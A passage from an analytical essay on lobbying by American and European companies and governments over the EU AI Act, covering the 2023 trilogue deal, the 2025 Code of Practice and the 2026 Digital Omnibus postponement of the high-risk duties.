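France's change of position fits this account well. In 2022 France proposed duties for providers of general-purpose AI, while American companies were already arguing that the law should regulate uses. Mistral was founded in May 2023 and put Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Emmanuel Macron, in charge of its EU relations. Vranken credits him with a key role in turning the government against the rules. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes Macron's own "overt lobbying" for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral.

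Mistral made almost the same argument as the Americans. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in a post, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). The French government had heard versions of this argument before, but now it also had a French company to protect.

But Wang draws the contrast too sharply. Before June 2023, the Parliament had already made a concession that American companies wanted when it stopped treating general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. Wang also overstates what the start-ups won by describing the December deal as merely encouraging self-regulation for most general-purpose models. The deal imposed binding transparency duties on all general-purpose models.

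The two groups of companies are also hard to separate. Mistral's founders had worked at Meta and Google, and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, was one of its main investors. TIME's *Mistral AI* reports that the company agreed a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, but that was two months after the negotiations, so it is weak evidence of what Mistral wanted during them.

*Lobbying in the European Union's AI Act* (Padeiro, 2024), a master's thesis, examines how five US companies lobbied the Council. It assumes that their lobbying had influence, so it cannot show whether the European companies had more influence. By March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) was arguing that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Big Tech had captured the process together. Most likely, the US companies had made the argument familiar in Brussels, and the start-ups gave the French and German governments a domestic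 reason to adopt it.

### What the negotiators agreed

The final session began on 6 December. Foo, Coulter and Mukherjee report in *Europe agrees landmark AI regulation deal* that negotiators talked for almost 24 hours, took a break, and then talked for nearly 15 more. The negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose AI by early Thursday, 7 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that police use of AI then delayed them. They announced a deal late on Friday.

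The deal created two levels of duties for general-purpose AI, which European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* sets out. All developers would have to draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish detailed summaries of their training content. Developers of high-impact models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that could spread widely through the products built on them, would also have to:

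- evaluate their models and test them with deliberate attacks
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the Commission
- protect the models against cyberattacks
- report on energy efficiency.

A new AI Office within the Commission would enforce these rules. Until technical standards were ready, developers of the high-impact models could rely on codes of practice to comply. This kept part of the French, German and Italian plan, but the codes were now a way to meet legal duties. A company that broke the Act's obligations could be fined €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

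| Issue | What US companies or their associations wanted | What the deal required |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Google: only the most capable, in high-risk uses | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk |
| Top tier | BSA and five other associations: no category without a clear link to risk | A tier for models with unusually high capabilities |
| Evaluation | Microsoft: no references to independent experts | Evaluation by the developer, with no outside evaluator in the published terms |
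| Copyright | Google, Microsoft and Meta: no duty to disclose | Public summaries of training content |
| Environment | Microsoft: energy efficiency instead of environmental impact | Reports on energy efficiency for the top tier |

The companies lost on the main question, since the Act would regulate models as well as uses. They did better on the details, especially outside evaluation and environmental reporting. They also got more room to argue that a system on the high-risk list was not high-risk. Negotiators had agreed to this in principle in October, despite criticism from the Parliament's lawyers.

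Observers disagreed about who had won. Corporate Europe Observatory called the deal a major victory for Big Tech, while GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez faire* says France tried "unsuccessfully" to water the Act down. Both descriptions are defensible, because the deal was weaker than the Parliament's June text in some respects but much stricter than the self-regulation France had asked for.

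### Was the deal rushed?

CCIA, one of the American associations behind the statement of 27 November, criticised the deal within hours. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), Daniel Friedlaender, the head of its Brussels office, said that "speed seems to have prevailed over quality" and that crucial details were still missing. The association welcomed the changes to the high-risk rules but regretted that negotiators had not discussed many critical parts in depth.

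BusinessEurope (2023), which represents European employers, found it worrying that negotiators had "rushed" such a complex law. But it called the deal a positive step and hoped later guidelines would answer the open questions.

Daniel Castro, vice president of the Washington think tank ITIF, went further. He said that lawmakers "should have hit pause" until they better understood what they were regulating, because bad laws are harder to fix than bad technology (ITIF, 2023). Lawmakers had indeed had to rewrite part of the bill halfway through because of ChatGPT. But AI was going to keep changing, and Castro didn't say how to judge when lawmakers understood it well enough to resume. He objected to making any law at this stage, so a longer negotiation in 2023 might not have satisfied him.

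The EU had been working on the bill for more than two and a half years, and American companies and officials had been sending comments for most of that time, which counts against the charge that it was rushed.

This is a good answer for most of the Act, including the high-risk rules, but a weaker one for general-purpose AI, because the 2021 impact assessment did not cover the rules proposed for it in 2023. The Parliament introduced its duties for foundation models only that spring, the plan for a top tier came in October, and the Commission offered its compromise less than three weeks before the final session.

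Even so, the largest companies had plenty of opportunity to comment, as Microsoft's early response to the tier shows. The deadlock also caused part of the time pressure. France, Germany and Italy reopened the question of foundation models four weeks before the last planned session, and DigitalEurope publicly supported them. CCIA signed the joint statement eleven days before the deal without asking for more time.

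The work that followed the deal supports both sides. The Council of the EU said in its 9 December press release, *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), that technical work would continue for some weeks. That work ran through January, and the Council added the final compromise text to the release on 2 February 2024, eight weeks after announcing the agreement. Friedlaender was therefore right that details were missing, and Foo and colleagues reported that settling them "could change the shape" of the law.

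However, the plan was always for officials to complete the text after the December agreement, and they had those eight weeks to do it. CCIA itself had called for improvements at this stage. The extra time could fix unclear drafting, but it was less suited to reopening the decision the industry disliked most, which was to regulate general-purpose models.

In these statements, CCIA, ITIF and BusinessEurope all commented on how quickly the EU had agreed on the law. None complained about how soon companies would have to comply.

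## 2024 to 2026: American pressure over when the rules apply

After the Council's final approval on 21 May 2024, the Act entered into force on 1 August. It was now too late to ask for slower negotiations, but companies and governments could still argue about when the duties should start. The Act introduced them in stages:

- bans on certain uses from 2 February 2025
- duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025
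- duties for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026
- duties for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2027.

Two of these stages depended on documents that did not yet exist. Companies needed technical standards to know how to meet the high-risk requirements. Developers of general-purpose models needed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they complied. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the Code, and about 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts. The experts were due to finish by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish the Code until 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began. A Commission official blamed the delay on "a number of requests" to keep the consultations open for longer (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

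Companies had only three weeks to prepare for the new legal duties, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them immediately. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, explained in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that enforcement would start a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

### The Trump administration's objections

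Vice President JD Vance criticized European regulation at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, three weeks after Donald Trump returned to office. "Excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry," he told the summit, according to VOA. CBS News quoted him as saying America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies.

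It is less clear whether Vance was attacking the AI Act itself. Nover (2025) included it among the laws he criticised, but IAPP reported that his specific references were to the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Vance did not ask the EU to change the AI Act's dates.

In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU sent a letter to the Commission and several European governments. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported that the Mission opposed adopting the code in its current form. *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), a Bloomberg article reprinted in The Star, cited an unnamed person who said the Mission also asked the EU to pause the AI Act's entire phased implementation unless it addressed the American concerns.

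*How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) describes a commentary in which the US government asked the Commission for a pause, "or at least" for changes to the Code. The administration wanted the Code to be more flexible and less prescriptive, follow the Act more closely, protect trade secrets better and explain how it related to EU copyright law. The administration also offered to send technical experts to explain its position, according to PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Pushes EU to Delay AI Regulations* (2025).

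In 2022 and 2023, US officials had mainly asked for different rules. Now they also wanted the rules to apply later. The two requests were connected, because a pause that lasts until the EU meets American objections is also a way to change the rules' content. The evidence for this letter is better than for the State Department's 2023 analysis, because two news organisations reported the request separately and the Commission confirmed that it had received the letter.

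Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, criticised the Code again at the end of July. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* that Kratsios argued US companies were being forced to sign it to get access to the European market. NBC News reported that he also criticised the Act around the time of the Davos meeting in January 2026.

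The argument continued that autumn. On 1 September 2026 the US called for deregulation of AI at a G20 ministerial meeting, according to Dominican Republic Post's *US pushes looser approach to AI regulation, while EU pushes new law* (2026). Kratsios presented a set of "Carolina Principles" there. The same day, the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, according to the blogger Vidal's *EEUU presiona al G20 a no regular la IA* (2026). A day later, in Digital Journal's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules, says EU tech chief* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, played down the gap between Brussels and Washington by pointing to the role of US courts.

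The most serious trade threats concerned European laws other than the AI Act. The US government's report on foreign trade barriers listed the AI Act two years in a row, according to the consumer group Public Citizen, but a listing carries no penalty. Section 301 of US trade law, however, allows the president to retaliate against unfair foreign practices. In July 2026, US lawmakers urged Trump to open a Section 301 investigation into the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which sets competition rules for the largest platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) also bases its argument on the Digital Markets Act.

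Congress may become less hostile to European rules. After Democrats won control in the November 2026 elections, *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?* (Echikson and Bologa, 2026) suggested that Europe could find new partners in Congress on technology regulation.

### How US companies split over the Code

Most of the large American developers signed the Code despite their government's objections. Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only one of the Code's three chapters.

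Anthropic was the most positive. According to Silicon Canals, it said the Code advanced "transparency, safety, and accountability", principles it had long supported. OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board formally approving the text. In its announcement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI also complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe, asked for compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups, and promoted its plans for data centres and schools.

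Google signed with more obvious reluctance. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it acknowledged that the final version was better than the first, but warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe. The US government also raised concerns about copyright and trade secrets in its commentary.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had called the proposed rules "unworkable and infeasible" in February, and on 18 July he announced that Meta would not sign the EU's AI Code. In a post quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025), he said the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

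xAI signed the chapter on safety and security, which covers only the most advanced models, and left out those on transparency and copyright. It must therefore prove by other means that it meets its duties in those two areas, as European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

Meta's refusal weakens Kratsios's claim that companies had to sign to get access to Europe. The Code was voluntary, and Meta could stay in the market if it found another way to show that it complied with the law. Kratsios was right, though, that companies had good reason to sign. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

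The companies had also helped to shape what they signed. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that model developers could attend special workshops with the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen US companies took part. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that civil society groups, publishers and smaller companies mostly had to use emojis to vote on questions and comments on an online platform. The Commission denied favouring anyone.

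Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, told Fortune (2025) that the political climate under Trump might have contributed to the weakening of the Code. He and other current and former lawmakers objected in particular to making some model tests voluntary. However, the Commission official quoted by Kroet had noticed no change in US companies' attitude to the Code since Trump took office.

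### Requests to stop the clock

In June 2025, Poland was about to propose to the other EU governments that they "stop the clock" on the Act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main US business lobby, wrote that it "strongly supports the delay" (Helzer and Torres, 2025). It pointed out that the AI Office was not fully operational, national authorities were underdeveloped, and the Code and sector-specific guidance were late.

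These are practical reasons for waiting, but the Chamber also wrote that "the problem isn't just timing, it's substance". It criticised vague definitions and the burden on American developers of general-purpose AI. A delay would give the authorities time to prepare but would not make the definitions clearer. The Chamber estimated the initial cost for a small firm with a high-risk system at €300,000 to €400,000, mostly above the range CEPS had estimated for a company setting up a quality management system from scratch.

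Nearly 50 chief executives of European companies made a similar request on 3 July, calling for a two-year pause, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. In their letter, quoted by Pinsent Masons, they asked for the pause to cover both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. In a post reproduced by TipRanks, Kaplan cited the letter when he announced that Meta would not sign the Code. Google and OpenAI did not ask for a pause when they announced that they would sign.

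The Commission rejected the idea the next day. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, according to IAPP. He also ruled out a grace period. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August as planned.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025, four months after ruling out a pause, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. The proposal, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, was part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional deal in early May 2026. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June, and the change was in force by late July, just before the high-risk duties would have begun.

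| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for making non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | Not in the original Act | December 2026 |

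Stand-alone systems therefore got 16 more months, and those built into products got 12. According to the Council of the EU, providers also have until 2 December 2026 to introduce ways of identifying AI-generated content, and machinery no longer falls directly under the Act, although the Commission can add AI requirements to the separate law on machinery.

The postponement helps American companies that sell high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) gives the example of Palantir, which supplies software to police forces in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. The postponement does much less for American developers of general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Omnibus even expanded the AI Office's role in enforcement.

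OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published on 31 July, listed the steps the company had taken to comply and asked for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules, but did not comment on the new dates. Nagrath, writing for the think tank ITIF in September, was still critical. She argued that the Act falls hardest on US firms, since seven of the 12 developers whose models have probably crossed the threshold for the strictest duties are American and only one is European. She wanted simpler rules and closer cooperation with Washington.

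She also objected to fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. The 7% she cited is the maximum for the most serious violations, while the limit for developers of general-purpose models is 3%. Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, so a 3% fine would be about $8.5 billion. Her objection has some force even at the lower rate, because that is a large sum compared with the roughly $13 billion a year that Microsoft expected from AI.

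European firms also complained that the EU's whole simplification campaign was too slow, costly and complicated, according to *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026).

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

EU lawmakers wanted more time to prepare the standards and other support that companies needed, according to a statement on the May deal carried in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that companies had worried about the August 2026 date because there were not enough standards and technical guidelines.

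This explanation fits the EU's choice of which duties to postpone. The high-risk rules depended on the missing standards, so the EU postponed them. Developers of general-purpose models had the Code by July 2025, and their duties started on time.

Late standards don't explain everything, however. The Commission had refused a pause in July 2025 even though companies were already complaining about missing guidance, and late standards are no reason to take machinery out of the Act. Worries about Europe's competitiveness help explain why the EU was willing to reopen the law. EU leaders had asked for action on competitiveness in October 2024, before Trump's election, and in November they called for a "simplification revolution". The AI proposal was one of a series that also covered subjects such as agriculture and chemicals. Poland's proposal and the chief executives' letter show strong European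 demand for a delay.

The evidence that American pressure caused the delay is weaker. The US asked for a pause in April 2025 and the Commission proposed one seven months later, but in between the Commission publicly rejected the idea and started applying the rules that the US government disliked most. If the US had forced the delay, the Omnibus would probably have postponed the duties for general-purpose models too. American pressure may still have strengthened the case for simplification, but any such effect is hard to measure because European companies and at least one government were asking for the same thing.

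The EU probably chose which duties to postpone according to which standards were late, while concern about competitiveness made a change politically possible. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that the delay solved much. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU "only bought (itself) more time". Her objection is to the Act's content, so a delay until December 2027 does not resolve it.

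### Earlier predictions and later events

OpenAI stayed in Europe, signed the Code, and said in July 2026 that millions of Europeans were using its tools every day. Altman had said that OpenAI would stop operating only if it could not comply, so staying was consistent with his statement, and it suggests that the final rules were possible to meet. The other large American developers, including Meta, also stayed. Nagrath cites 2025 figures in which American chatbots had more than 95% of European chatbot traffic.

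Some American AI products reached Europe late, but the best-known delays involved laws other than the AI Act. Google held back its chatbot Bard until July 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator raised privacy concerns. Meta paused the European launch of its assistant in June 2024 after the same regulator objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' posts. It released the assistant there in March 2025. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for delaying its Apple Intelligence features, which reached European iPhones in spring 2025. All three products arrived before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so those duties did not directly delay them.

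The State Department's warnings about productivity and investment are harder to check. Helzer and Torres point out that only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI in 2024, while 98% of small US businesses used at least one "AI-enabled tool". These figures probably measure different things, since a tool with some AI in it is a very broad category. They also can't show the effect of the Act's duties, because none applied until February 2025. The high-risk duties, which worried small firms most, still have not started.

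The American argument about who the law would hurt has also changed. In 2023 the State Department warned that the law would favour companies that could afford to comply. By 2026 Nagrath was arguing that it put America's largest technology companies at a disadvantage. Both could be true if small European firms struggle with the high-risk rules while large American ones have most of the duties for general-purpose models, but the effect of the high-risk rules on small European firms remains untested.

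US officials were right to warn in their 2022 non-paper that standards might not be ready when the Act took effect. Four years later, the EU postponed the high-risk duties largely for that reason. The delay also supports part of the industry's complaint in December 2023 that the EU had moved too fast, although the problem was the time allowed for preparation after the deal rather than the length of the negotiations. There is less support for the non-paper's related warning about a lack of notified bodies, since lawmakers justified the delay by citing standards and guidance.
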